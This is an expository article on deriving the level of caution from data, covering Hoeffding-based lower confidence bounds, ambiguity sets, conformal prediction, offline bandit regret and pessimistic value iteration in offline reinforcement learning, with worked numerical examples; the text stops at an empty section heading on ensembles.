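# Setting the level of pessimism from confidence bounds, ambiguity sets and conformal coverage

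## What does it mean to derive caution from data?

Pessimism, in statistics and decision theory, means valuing each option below its best estimate by an amount that grows with the uncertainty about it. It is useful when decisions rest on limited data, as when a hospital compares two treatments, a retailer decides how much to stock, or a computer program learns to act from old logs. Users can set the amount by feel, or they can choose how cautious to be and compute it from the data with one of three families of methods. Lower confidence bounds, from statistics and machine learning, give a value that each option's true value is unlikely to fall below. Distributionally robust optimization, a branch of operations research, plans for the worst probability distribution in a set around the observed one. Conformal prediction turns the forecasts of any predictive model into sets of outcomes that contain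 the true one with a stated probability.

All three address the same problem. An option can look best because it is good or because its estimate is noisy, and the estimate alone doesn't show which. The simplest setting for studying this is the multi-armed bandit, a set of options, or arms, each with an unknown average reward. Each trial of an arm returns one random reward. In the offline version, the trials are over and the task is to pick one arm using the recorded rewards. The natural rule is to estimate each arm's value by the average of its observed rewards and pick the arm with the highest average.

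Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a case where choosing the arm with the highest average reward goes badly. The best arm always returns 1/2 and accounts for most of the data. Every other arm returns 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, and has very few recorded trials, perhaps just one. A single lucky trial gives a poor arm an average of 1, above the best arm's 1/2. With ten such arms, each tried once, at least one has an average of 1 about 94 percent of the time.

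A larger record does not necessarily fix this. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which arm 1 has a true mean of 1 and arm 2 has a true mean of 0. Every reward carries bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise with a standard deviation of 1, and arm 2 appears exactly once however long the record grows. Arm 1's average is below 1 half of the time, and arm 2's single reward is 1 or more at least 15 percent of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives an expected loss of at least 0.075 at every sample size, because all the extra trials go to arm 1, which was already well measured.

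### From an estimate to a lower bound

A rule that discounts for noise needs a measure of it, usually the standard error. This is the typical distance between an average and the true mean, and it equals the standard deviation of a single reward divided by the square root of n, the number of trials. Suppose option A has 1,000 trials and a mean reward of 0.60, while option B has 100 trials and a mean reward of 0.72. If each trial is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the standard errors are about 0.015 for A and 0.045 for B, so B has the higher average but the less certain one.

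A confidence interval turns this kind of measure into a range, using a procedure that captures the true mean in at least a fraction 1 − δ of repeated data sets. Here δ is the failure probability and 1 − δ is the coverage level. A cautious chooser cares only about the lower end of the range. A lower confidence bound (LCB) is a number, computed from the data, that lies below the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability describes the procedure over repeated data sets, because any particular bound, once computed, either lies below the true mean or does not.

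Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1994), a reprint of his 1963 paper, supplies the standard tool for computing such a bound. The inequality requires that the rewards be independent and that each have a known range, and nothing else about the shape of their distribution matters. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, for sums of variables with arbitrary ranges. For the average of n rewards between 0 and 1 it becomes

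P(average − true mean ≥ w) ≤ exp(−2nw²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for w gives w = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)). The average minus w is then a lower bound that fails with probability at most δ. Halving w takes four times as many trials.

This covers one option, and a chooser with k options looks at all of them. One bad bound anywhere can mislead the choice, because a bound that is too high is exactly the kind that wins a comparison. The union bound deals with this by addition. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/k, the chance that any of the k fails is at most k × δ/k = δ, and the argument holds whether or not the options' results are related to one another. Putting δ/k in place of δ gives the width

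w = √(ln(k/δ) / (2n)).

The same two steps underlie ordinary machine learning. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, apply Hoeffding's inequality to the error rate of one candidate classifier and then take a union bound over the whole class of candidates, so the resulting bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm.

With k = 2 and δ = 0.05, ln(k/δ) is ln 40, or about 3.69, and the example works out as follows.

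| Option | Trials | Mean reward | Width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.043 | 0.557 |
| B | 100 | 0.72 | 0.136 | 0.584 |

The LCB rule selects the option with the highest lower bound, which is B. B's penalty is about three times as large as A's, but its average is 0.12 higher, which more than offsets the difference. If B had reached the same average in only 50 trials, its width would be 0.192 and its lower bound 0.528, below A's, so the rule would select A. The choice switches from A to B at 70 trials.

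B may still be worse than A, even though it was chosen. Both lower bounds would hold if the true means were 0.60 for A and 0.59 for B. With probability at least 0.95, both bounds hold, and in that case B's true mean is at least 0.584. Bandit analysis covers how far such a choice can fall short of the best option.

Practitioners often set caution as a multiple of the standard error. For success-or-failure rewards, the widths correspond to penalty multipliers of about 2.8 for A and 3.0 for B. The textbook interval, which treats the average as normally distributed, would subtract 1.96 standard errors from each for the same δ, but it is an approximation that improves with n. Chen and colleagues call Hoeffding's inequality often conservative, especially when the standard deviation is much smaller than the range allows. That slack is small here, because success-or-failure rewards with a mean near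 one half have almost the largest standard deviation possible for rewards between 0 and 1.

Published versions of the rule differ in their constants, and the difference can change which option wins. Rashidinejad and colleagues use ln(2k/δ), which guards against estimates that are too low as well as too high. This increases the widths in the example to 0.047 for A and 0.148 for B, and B still wins, by 0.572 to 0.553. Chen and colleagues allow Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and subtract √(2 ln(4k/δ) / n). On the same data, that penalty lowers A to 0.499 and B to 0.401, so A wins. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the Gaussian penalty allows for more noise than can occur in this example. The penalty therefore depends on an assumption about the noise as well as on the data, and in this case the assumption determines the choice.

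### The max-min form

The LCB rule is one case of a more general procedure. Build a set U of possibilities from the data, in such a way that U contains the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. Then apply the max-min rule, which chooses the action whose worst result over U is best:

choose the action a that maximizes min over u in U of value(a, u).

If the truth lies in U, the value of the chosen action cannot be lower than its minimum over U. That minimum is therefore a certificate, meaning a lower bound on the action's value that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The three families differ in what U contains and in the parameter that controls its size.

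For lower confidence bounds, U is a list of intervals, one per option, and δ sets the level of pessimism. In the example, A's mean may lie between 0.557 and 1, and B's between 0.584 and 1. Each option's value depends only on its own mean, so its worst case is the bottom of its interval, and the max-min rule reduces to comparing lower bounds.

In distributionally robust optimization, U is a ball of probability distributions around a central one, usually the observed frequencies. Operations researchers call this ball an ambiguity set. Its radius, the greatest distance from the center that a distribution in the set may have, controls the level of pessimism. For a success-or-failure reward, the success rate describes the whole distribution. One measure of distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Under this measure,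 a ball of radius 0.136 around B's observed frequencies has a worst success rate of 0.584, which is the same as the LCB. In larger problems, such as stocking many products whose sales rise and fall together, the ball contains patterns of joint demand that separate intervals would miss. Because the radius is a distance, a user who wants a stated failure probability δ needs a further theorem to convert δ into a radius.

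Conformal prediction returns a set of possible outcomes for the next case. Given a patient's test results, for example, it returns a set of diagnoses that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. This coverage level sets the degree of pessimism. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) study how a decision maker should act on such a set. They prove that, when the only guarantee on the sets is their average coverage, the max-min rule is minimax optimal, meaning that no other rule does better against the least favorable data distribution consistent with that coverage.

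An interval for a mean serves a different purpose from a set of outcomes. In the running example, suppose the true success rates are close to 0.60 and 0.72. A 95 percent set for a single trial of either option must then include both success and failure, since each happens more than 5 percent of the time. The worst outcome is failure for both options, so the max-min rule cannot separate them. The intervals can still help someone who will use the chosen option thousands of times and therefore cares about its mean. But at this coverage level, the data don't help someone who will use it once and wants a guarantee about that one result.

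### Three sources of error

A data-based choice can fail because of sampling noise, because the statistical model is wrong, or because conditions have changed. These causes can all produce the same disappointing result, but their remedies have little in common.

Sampling noise is the error due to chance in a finite number of trials. B may have ha​d unusually good luck in its hundred trials. More trials reduce this error at a known rate, so 400 trials would halve B's width to 0.068.

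A model is wrong, or misspecified, when the true process violates an assumption behind the bound. Suppose B's 100 trials came in 25 groups of four, and the members of a group always succeeded or failed together. The average is still 0.72, but it comes from only 25 independent results. The correct width is therefore 0.272, twice the one in the table, and B's lower bound falls to 0.448, well below A's. Someone who put n = 100 into the formula would have reported 0.584 with 95 percent confidence and picked B, although the same rule picks A when the bound is calculated correctly. More trials do not fix the mistake, because the formula still counts each group four times.

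Under distribution shift, conditions change, so the process at the time of use differs from the one that produced the data. If B succeeded 72 percent of the time last year but succeeds 50 percent of the time now, the bound of 0.584 was correct for last year but is wrong today. A record of 10,000 trials from last year would make this worse, because it would shrink the width to 0.014 and give the user a tighter bound on a success rate that no longer applies.

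In offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy for a sequence of decisions from a fixed data set, authors often use "distribution shift" to describe poor data coverage in an environment that stays fixed. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) uses the term for a gap between the data and what an optimal policy would encounter, and Chen and colleagues use it in much the same way. The gap arises because the behavior policy, which collected the data, rarely took the actions that a good policy would take. Few trials of an action mean a wide interval, so the problem appears in an LCB as sampling noise. Yin and colleagues list the approximation of value functions, which involves the choice of model, as a separate difficulty.

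The standard derivations address only sampling noise. Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent observations with a known range, and it bounds the mean of the process that generated the record. Setting δ to 0.05 limits the probability that sampling error makes the bound fail to 5 percent if those assumptions hold, but makes no allowance for the assumptions being false. An ambiguity set whose radius comes from sampling theory has the same limit, since the radius covers the distance from the observed frequencies to the process that generated them, and a process that has since changed may lie farther away. Conformal prediction needs no model of how outcomes are distributed, which removes one large source of misspecification. It does need exchangeability, the assumption that the joint distribution of the data points, including the next case, does not depend on their order. A change in conditions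 between the last recorded case and the next one breaks that assumption.

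## What does choosing by the lower confidence bound guarantee in a bandit problem?

The certificate for an LCB choice does not show how much better another option might have been. That shortfall is the simple regret, the value of the best option minus the value of the option chosen, and for the LCB rule a bound on it takes one line. Write m for an option's average reward, w for the width of its interval and μ for its true mean. Suppose that every true mean lies between m − w and m + w, and call the chosen option c and the best option b. Then

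μ(c) ≥ m(c) − w(c) ≥ m(b) − w(b) ≥ μ(b) − 2w(b).

The first inequality holds because c's lower bound is below its true mean, and the second because the rule picks the highest lower bound. The third holds because b's average is at most w(b) below its true mean. The regret is therefore at most 2w(b), twice the width of the best option's interval. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) treat this inequality as folklore in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and could not trace it to an earlier paper.

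In the running example, the two-sided confidence widths are 0.047 for A and 0.148 for B, and the rule selects B. If B is better, the regret is zero. If A is better, the regret is at most 0.094 with probability at least 0.95. Using the observed averages lowers this bound to 0.075, because the confidence intervals put A's mean at 0.647 or less and B's at 0.572 or more.

B's own width does not appear in that guarantee. Even if a poor option's few trials went unusually well, its lower bound still lies below its true mean. The rule can choose it only if its true mean is above the best option's lower bound, in which case choosing it loses little reward. Jiang and Xie write that the guarantee "only pays for how much we under-estimate the optimal policy".

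The proof also works with any other option in place of b. Suppose the best option has hardly any trials, but another that is only 0.02 worse has 10,000. The regret is then at most 0.02 plus twice the second option's small width.

Picking the highest average has a weaker guarantee, because the same kind of argument bounds its regret by w(b) + w(c), which includes the width of whichever option the rule chooses. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any record of at least 500 trials, there is a bandit problem in which each trial goes to the best arm with probability of at least 0.9, yet picking the highest average has an expected regret of at least 0.29.

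The argument also works for goals other than a high average reward. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) applies it to measures of risk, which depend on the whole distribution of rewards. The method estimates that distribution for each policy, bounds the error, and subtracts a multiple of the bound from the policy's estimated score. The regret again depends only on the estimation error for the optimal policy.

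### How the guarantee depends on data coverage

Twice the best option's width is small only if the record contains enough trials of that option. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure how well the record covers the best option with a coefficient, C*. They assume the behavior policy picked an option at random, with fixed probabilities, in each of N trials. In a bandit, C* is 1 divided by the probability of picking the best option, so C* = 4 means that on average a quarter of the trials went to the best option.

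The best arm then has about N/C* trials. Once N is at least 8C* ln(1/δ), it very probably has at least half that number, and putting this into the width gives

regret ≤ 2√(C* ln(2k/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where k is the number of arms. With ten arms, 10,000 trials and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.10 when C* is 4 and 0.31 when C* is 40. The user doesn't need to know C* to apply the rule, although without it nobody can compute this bound in advance. Setting δ = 1/N turns the result into one about expected regret, which shrinks like √(C*/N) apart from a logarithmic factor.

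Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that this rate is the best possible when C* is at least 2, because every rule has an expected regret of order √(C*/N) on some bandit problem with that coverage.

When C* is below 2, the best arm receives more than half of the trials on average. A rule that ignores the rewards and picks the most frequently tried arm will then choose the best arm, except with a probability that falls exponentially with N. With C* = 1.5 and 200 trials, Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound on the expected regret is below 0.00001, while √(C*/N) is about 0.09. When C* is above 2, the same rule can fail completely, because a bad arm may be the one tried most often.

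Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no setting of δ makes the LCB rule work for both kinds of data. A very small δ makes the penalties so large that they swamp the averages, and the rule then picks the most-tried arm. Shrinking the penalties toward zero makes it pick the arm with the highest average. To match the exponential rate at C* = 1.5, the penalty has to grow like a power of N, and a penalty that large makes the rule worse than √(C*/N) on some problem with C* = 6. The choice between the two rules therefore has to rest on knowledge from outside the reward data, such as knowing that a competent expert made the decisions. The user can count how often each arm appears in the record, but C* also depends on which arm is best, which the user is still trying to find out.

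In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information before choosing, such as a patient's type, and the best arm may differ from one context to another. C* is now the largest ratio, over contexts, between how often a context arises in use and how often the record pairs it with its best arm. For S contexts, where S is at least 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the LCB rule's expected regret is of the order of

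√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N,

again apart from logarithms, and that no rule can improve on this for any value of C*. The second term covers contexts in which the best arm never appears in the record. As C* approaches 1 the first term disappears, and the regret shrinks like 1/N, which is the rate for imitating an expert.

Counting trials is no longer the better strategy here, because a small C* no longer guarantees that the best arm has a majority of the trials in every context. Suppose C* is 1.1 and one context arises 5 percent of the time. The best arm in that context must supply at least 4.5 percent of the record, but a bad arm in the same context may supply as much as 9.1 percent, so only the rewards can show which of the two is better.

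The theorem is about rates, and its penalty would be too large to be of much use in practice. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' contextual version, the penalty is √(2000 ln(2Sk/δ)/n), where n is the number of trials of an arm in a context. This is about 63 times the corresponding bandit penalty. With two contexts, two arms and δ = 0.05, it exceeds the range of possible rewards until n passes 10,000. Proofs for sequential problems, where actions also affect later states, have the same problem.

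### Does the worst case favor pessimism?

Xiao and colleagues dispute that results of this kind single out pessimism as the right attitude. They study every rule that picks the arm with the highest index

average + λ/√n,

where n is the arm's number of trials and λ is a number that the user fixes in advance. The noise may be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, or anything with tails no heavier than that. Let β = √(2 ln(k/δ)). Setting λ = −β gives the LCB rule, and λ = 0 gives the highest average. Setting λ = β gives the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which picks the option with the highest plausible value and is a standard method for learners who can go on experimenting.

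When every interval contains its arm's true mean, each arm's average is within β/√n of that mean, so any index with λ between −β and β is within 2β/√n of it. Choosing by such an index therefore gives a regret of at most 4β/√n_min, where n_min is the number of trials of the least-tried arm. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee an expected regret below a constant times 1/√n_min. All these rules, whether pessimistic, neutral or optimistic, are therefore minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

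This is consistent with the results on C* because the two analyses allow different worst cases. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of trials of each arm and allow any arm to be the best. The best arm can then be the least-tried one, in which case pessimism offers no protection. Rashidinejad and colleagues fix C*, which guarantees the best arm a share of the trials and so rules this case out. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) reconcile the two papers in this way in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*. The standard used by Xiao and colleagues is also very lenient when trials are unevenly divided among the arms. If one arm has a single trial, n_min is 1, and a rule can lose a large fraction of the possible reward and still count as optimal.

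More detailed bounds do differ between the rules. In the table, an arm's "gap" is how far its true mean falls below the best arm's. Each bound uses the good arm that makes it smallest and omits a final term of δ.

| Rule | λ | Bound on expected regret | Data that make it small |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCB | −β | gap of a good arm + 2β/√n for that arm | Many trials of one good arm |
| Highest average | 0 | gap of a good arm + β/√n for that arm + the largest β/√n among worse arms | Many trials of a good arm and of every worse arm |
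| UCB | β | gap of a good arm + the largest 2β/√n among worse arms | Many trials of every arm worse than some good arm |

Xiao and colleagues checked these patterns in simulations with 100 arms, whose true means ran from 1 down to about 0 in steps of 0.01. In one data set, 30 percent of the trials went to the best arm and the remaining arms shared the rest equally. In another, the 10th-best arm received the 30 percent. The LCB rule had the lowest regret in both cases, averaged over 500 runs. When the best arm, or the ten best arms, instead received very few trials and the others shared the rest, UCB did best. It could rule out the bad arms that had been sampled often and pick one of the few with little data, while the LCB rule chose an arm that had been sampled often.

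Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can match the best performer on every problem, even with two arms. They construct two problems that mirror each other, with arm 1 better in the first and arm 2 better in the second. For each problem, a rule that leans toward the better arm does extremely well there and remains within a constant factor of minimax optimal. Any single rule falls behind at least one of these two rules by a factor that grows without limit as the data accumulate. In online bandits, by contrast, some rules are asymptotically optimal on every problem in a suitable class.

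However, the factor is a ratio of very small numbers. In the pair of problems used in the proof, with 100 trials of each arm, the true means are 0 and 1, and the neutral rule picks the wrong arm about once in a trillion data sets. A specialist reduces that error rate by an enormous factor but gains almost no reward. The impossibility result therefore matters less for a practical choice than the simulations, where the rules differ because some arms have too few trials.

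### What a preference for pessimism assumes

The first of Xiao and colleagues' two arguments for the LCB rule is that the data patterns that suit optimism are rarer. Suppose that some arms are well measured, with unlimited trials, that the others have one trial each, and that every choice of the well-measured arms is equally likely. UCB then has the better bound in the table only if the well-measured arms are exactly the worst ones. With five of ten arms well measured, this happens for one pattern out of 252, but with one of two arms well measured, it happens half the time.

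To compare actual performance rather than bounds, Xiao and colleagues also simulated up to 10,000 problems for each number of arms, with either a half or a quarter of the arms well measured. The share of problems on which the LCB rule did best quickly approached 1 as the number of arms grew. In their two-armed simulations, LCB and UCB each did best on half of the problems.

These counts depend on the assumption that an arm's number of trials is unrelated to its quality. If the people who collected the data favored good options, as doctors and managers usually try to do, the case for pessimism is stronger than it appears from the counts. If the data cover old products and the untested options are newer and mostly better, the pattern that was rare in the counts becomes common.

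The other argument compares rules by a different standard. Xiao and colleagues divide a rule's regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value, defined as the expected error of a good estimator that already knows which arm is best. They call the worst case of this ratio a weighted-minimax criterion. For the LCB rule, the ratio never exceeds a constant times √(ln N), where N is the total number of trials, so the rule is nearly optimal by this standard. For UCB and for choosing the highest average, the ratio can exceed that level by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the data set.

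This criterion allows a large regret when the best arm has few trials, because that arm's value is hard to estimate, but it counts even a small regret heavily when the best arm has many. It therefore suits someone who minds missing a well-documented winner much more than missing an undocumented one, such as a hospital that has to justify its treatments from its own records. It is much less suitable for a laboratory that is screening compounds for one exceptional drug and expects most of its choices to fail.

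The argument is also somewhat circular. The LCB rule guarantees regret of at most 2w(b), and the criterion divides regret by a quantity that behaves much like w(b), so the rule's good score is unsurprising. Xiao and colleagues themselves present the result as a characterization of pessimism, which is beneficial when the data are informative about the best arm's value. They also point to an older justification by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, who derived the max-min rule in 1989 from axioms about preferences, but this too is convincing only to those who accept the aversion to uncertainty that the axioms include.

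### When the learner can keep experimenting

A learner that makes only one final choice cannot use anything it would learn from trying a risky option. Sentenac and colleagues study a learner that starts with N recorded trials and then makes T more choices, observing a reward and updating its estimates after each one. They measure its total regret over the T rounds, first against the best arm and then against the behavior policy, which keeps picking arms in the recorded proportions.

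When T = 1, the problem is offline, and LCB and UCB have the same worst-case regret against the best arm, on the order of 1/√n_min. As T increases, UCB's regret against the best arm eventually grows like √(kT), so its average loss per round shrinks toward zero. The LCB rule's worst-case regret grows in proportion to T, because the rule may never try the best arm and so never collect the data that would correct its mistake.

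If all N records come from one arm, the LCB rule can fall behind the behavior policy by at most about √(2 ln(k/δ)/N) per round. UCB has to try the unknown arms, and on some problems this makes it fall behind that policy by at least √(kT)/10 in total, for any T up to kN. Sentenac and colleagues conclude that LCB has the better guarantees when T is small and the data are uneven, while UCB does when T is much larger than N or the trials are spread evenly over the arms.

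In their simulations, whether it is better to subtract the confidence width (LCB) or add it (UCB) can depend on the horizon. Ten of the 20 arms have 200 recorded trials each and succeed half of the time, and the other ten have no recorded trials. In one version, all the unrecorded arms succeed a quarter of the time, and LCB does better than UCB over both 200 and 2,000 rounds. In the other version, one unrecorded arm succeeds three quarters of the time. LCB never tries it and so loses 0.25 per round, or 50 over 200 rounds and 500 over 2,000. UCB loses more than this by exploring over 200 rounds, but far less over 2,000.

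Sentenac and colleagues also propose an algorithm that switches between the two rules. Before each round, it computes an exploration budget, a conservative estimate of how much reward the learner can risk without falling too far below what the LCB rule would have earned. If the budget is positive, it plays UCB's choice, and otherwise it plays LCB's. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to options whose average reward is a linear function of their features.

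They tested the method on mobile advertising data from Avazu, where each arm was a model that predicted which advertisement a user would click. When a new model was better than the old one that had collected the data, LCB earned more clicks over 3,000 rounds and UCB earned more over 300,000. When the old model was the best, LCB did better over both horizons. The new algorithm came close to the better of the two in each case. All three algorithms earned more than the model that scored best on held-out data from the old model, because the old model's choices had biased that data.

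The user must still set how cautious the algorithm is, through a parameter that determines how much reward it may risk. At zero the algorithm is the LCB rule, and at large values it behaves like UCB. Its guarantees hold for every positive value, but raising the value reduces regret against the best arm at the expense of protection against falling below the behavior policy. Sentenac and colleagues found that values between 0.1 and 1 worked best in their experiments, but the theory does not specify which value to use.

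## How is the penalty computed in offline reinforcement learning, and why do practitioners retune it?

In a bandit, an action affects only the immediate reward, but many decisions also affect what comes next. A patient's first treatment, for example, can change their condition before the second. The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, in which a run lasts H steps. At each step the learner observes a state, takes an action, collects a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies an action for every state at every step, and its value is the expected total reward of a run, which is at most H. In the offline version, the learner has K recorded runs, called trajectories. Regret is now the difference in value between the best policy and the learned one.

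Estimates that are too high by chance do more harm in offline reinforcement learning than in a bandit. If the estimated value of a rarely visited state is too high, so is the estimate for every earlier action that leads to it, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate at each step will move toward that state.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prevent this by subtracting a penalty at every step. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backward. At step h it computes, for each state s and action a,

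Q(s, a) = estimate of [reward + V(next state)] − Γ(s, a).

Here V(next state) is the cautious value the algorithm has already computed for step h + 1, and Γ is the penalty. The algorithm raises negative results to zero and caps the rest at H − h + 1, the most reward that can still follow. In state s, the policy takes the action with the highest Q, and that Q becomes V(s), which the algorithm then uses to compute step h − 1.

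Suppose a run has two steps. At the second step, with the penalties already subtracted, the best action is worth 0.5 in state X and 0.3 in state Y. An action at the first step earned an average reward of 0.2 and led to X in 80 percent of the records and to Y in the other 20 percent. Its estimate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.66. If its own penalty is 0.1, its Q is 0.56, which includes the penalties from both steps.

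The penalty is valid if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within Γ of the number that unlimited data would give for the same V. This has to hold for all states, actions and steps at once. Jin and colleagues prove that a valid penalty guarantees

regret ≤ 2 × the sum over steps of the average Γ along the optimal policy's path.

The proof resembles the one for bandits. When Γ is valid, each Q is at most 2Γ below its unlimited-data value and never above it. The V computed for the starting state is therefore a lower bound on the learned policy's value. Along the optimal policy's path, the Q at each step is too low by at most 2Γ, so the optimal value exceeds this V by at most the sum above. With H = 1, this becomes the bandit bound, twice the best option's width. As in a bandit, poor data coverage of other choices does not loosen the bound.

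### A penalty larger than any possible return

The theorem holds for any valid Γ, so the remaining work is to find one. Jin and colleagues do this for linear problems, in which a known list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(s, a), determines the expected reward and the transition probabilities through linear formulas. The algorithm estimates each step by a regression on these features, and the penalty is

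Γ(s, a) = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ).

The matrix Λ is the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded state-action pairs at that step. The square root behaves like 1/√n, where n is the amount of data in the direction of φ. If each state-action pair has a feature of its own, it equals 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of recorded visits. The factor β plays the part of the penalty multiplier, and the theorem sets it to

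β = c · dH · √(ln(2dHK/δ)),

where c is an "absolute constant" to which the theorem gives no value.

With d = 10, H = 20, K = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, β is about 853. If the features have length 1 and the data spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions, each direction has 1,000 records. The square root is then about 0.032 and the penalty is about 27 per step, which is more than the largest possible return for the whole run, 20.

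With this penalty the algorithm learns nothing. No action can earn more than 1 at the last step, so subtracting 27 makes every Q-value negative, and the algorithm raises them all to zero. The same happens at step 19 and every earlier step, so all actions tie at zero. Putting all 10,000 records in a single direction would lower the penalty in that direction to 8.5, which is still far too large. With evenly spread data, the penalty falls to 1 only at about 10 million trajectories, and guaranteeing a regret of at most 2, a tenth of the maximum return, takes about 5 billion.

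Raising the failure probability δ barely lowers β, because δ appears only inside a logarithm under a square root. Raising it from 0.05 to 1, which gives up the guarantee altogether, lowers β from 853 to 780. A user who finds the method too cautious therefore can't fix it by changing δ.

### Where the slack comes from

Part of the excess comes from reusing data. The regression at step h predicts reward plus V(next state), but V came from the same trajectories, so its errors may be related to the noise in the regression. Because a bound for one fixed V does not cover this, the proof takes a union bound over the value functions that the algorithm might produce, which makes β grow with d.

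Jin and colleagues also analyze a version that splits the trajectories into H groups and uses a separate group for each step. V is then independent of the data in the next regression, and β grows only with √d. In the example, β falls to about 267 if the unspecified constant is again 1. But each step now has only 500 trajectories, so the penalty rises from 27 to about 37. Jin and colleagues note that splitting helps when the horizon is of a smaller order than the dimension, but in this example the horizon is twice the dimension.

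The factor H in β is a further source of slack. It allows for the possibility that the value of the next state varies over the whole range from 0 to H, whatever the data show. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, call a penalty of order H/√n crude for this reason. They study problems with finitely many states and actions, and replace it with

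Γ = 2√(Var · L / n) + 14HL / n, where L = ln(HSA/δ).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of recorded visits to the state-action pair at that step, and Var is the estimated variance of the reward plus the next state's value. If an action always leads to the same result, the first term is zero and the penalty shrinks like 1/n.

A problem with ten state-action pairs is a linear problem with d = 10, so the two approaches can be compared on the same data. The table uses H = 20, δ = 0.05 and an equal number of visits to each pair, with unspecified constants set to 1. The "spread" is the square root of Var.

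| Penalty per step | 10,000 trajectories | 1,000,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27 | 3.0 |
| Linear, with data split by step | 37 | 4.3 |
| Finite problem, H√(L/n) | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Variance-aware, spread 10 | 4.1 | 0.21 |
| Variance-aware, spread 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.064 |
| Variance-aware, spread 0 | 2.3 | 0.023 |

Most of the drop from 27 comes from analyzing the ten pairs directly, which removes the factor of d. With 10,000 trajectories, the variance-aware penalty is larger than the cruder one because the term with the constant 14 dominates. It becomes the smaller of the two only in larger data sets.

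A quantity between 0 and 20 can have a standard deviation of at most 10, but it can't reach that maximum at every step. When the learner follows a fixed policy, the step-by-step variances add up to no more than the variance of the total return, which is at most 100. Over 20 steps they average at most 5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.2. With that value, guaranteeing a regret of at most 2 takes about 1.4 million trajectories, compared with 13 million under the cruder penalty. In Yin and Wang's general results, the data needed grows with the number of steps H as H⁴ under the cruder penalty and as H³ under the variance-aware one, and H³ is the best possible rate in the worst case.

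*Pessimistic Nonlinear Least-Squares Value Iteration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) extends variance weighting to nonlinear value functions by giving noisier observations less weight in the regression. It measures uncertainty at a state-action pair by how much two candidate functions can differ there while nearly agreeing on the recorded data. If they can differ only slightly, the data determine the value at that pair closely.

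Their regret bound grows with √(ln N), where N is the number of candidate functions, whereas an earlier result for a narrower class grew with ln N. For a model with ten parameters that can each take 1,000 values, ln N is 69 and its square root is 8.3. But the proof assumes that the behavior policy's data can distinguish any two candidates that differ anywhere. Pessimism was attractive because it could do without such broad coverage.

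### The shape of the confidence set

A penalty also depends on the shape of the confidence set used to compute it. In *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) study this for contextual bandits in which the expected reward is φᵀθ for an unknown vector θ. They rescale the coordinates so that the data are equally informative in every direction, then apply the max-min rule to a region around the least-squares estimate of θ. They compare the familiar choice of region, a ball, with a box and the other shapes that the ℓp norms produce.

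Let v be the optimal policy's average feature vector, expressed in the coordinates that match the rescaling. With n observations, the regret bounds are

ball: √(8 ln(d/δ)/n) × √d × the length of v,

box: √(8 ln(d/δ)/n) × the sum of the absolute coordinates of v.

That sum never exceeds √d times the length, so the bound for the box is never worse. With d = 100, the box's bound is ten times smaller if v lies along one axis, and equal to the other bound if all of v's coordinates have the same size. When each context-action pair has its own feature, the box gives the ordinary LCB rule. Li and colleagues prove that only the box is minimax optimal, up to logarithmic factors, for every class of problems in their comparison. Their proofs do not extend to problems with later states.

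These rules compute the penalty from a policy's average features, which can give a smaller penalty than penalizing each context separately. Suppose a policy's features are φ in one context and −φ in another, and the two contexts are equally common. An error in θ that raises the first value estimate lowers the second by the same amount, so the policy's average value is known exactly and its penalty is zero. A rule that adds up the uncertainty in each context would still penalize the policy for both.

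Jiang and Xie describe a similar approach for sequential problems, in which the algorithm values a whole policy by the lowest prediction among all value functions that fit the data well enough. A threshold defines "well enough", and theory sets it in proportion to

H² · ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n

when returns lie between 0 and H. Here |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies, and n is the number of recorded transitions. Searching this set directly is usually impractical. The computable version therefore drops the threshold and minimizes the policy's predicted value plus λ times the misfit to the data. In suitable problems some λ reproduces any given threshold, but the matching λ differs between policies and nobody knows it in advance. The user now sets λ, and δ no longer appears in the algorithm.

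### Ensembles as implicit lower bounds

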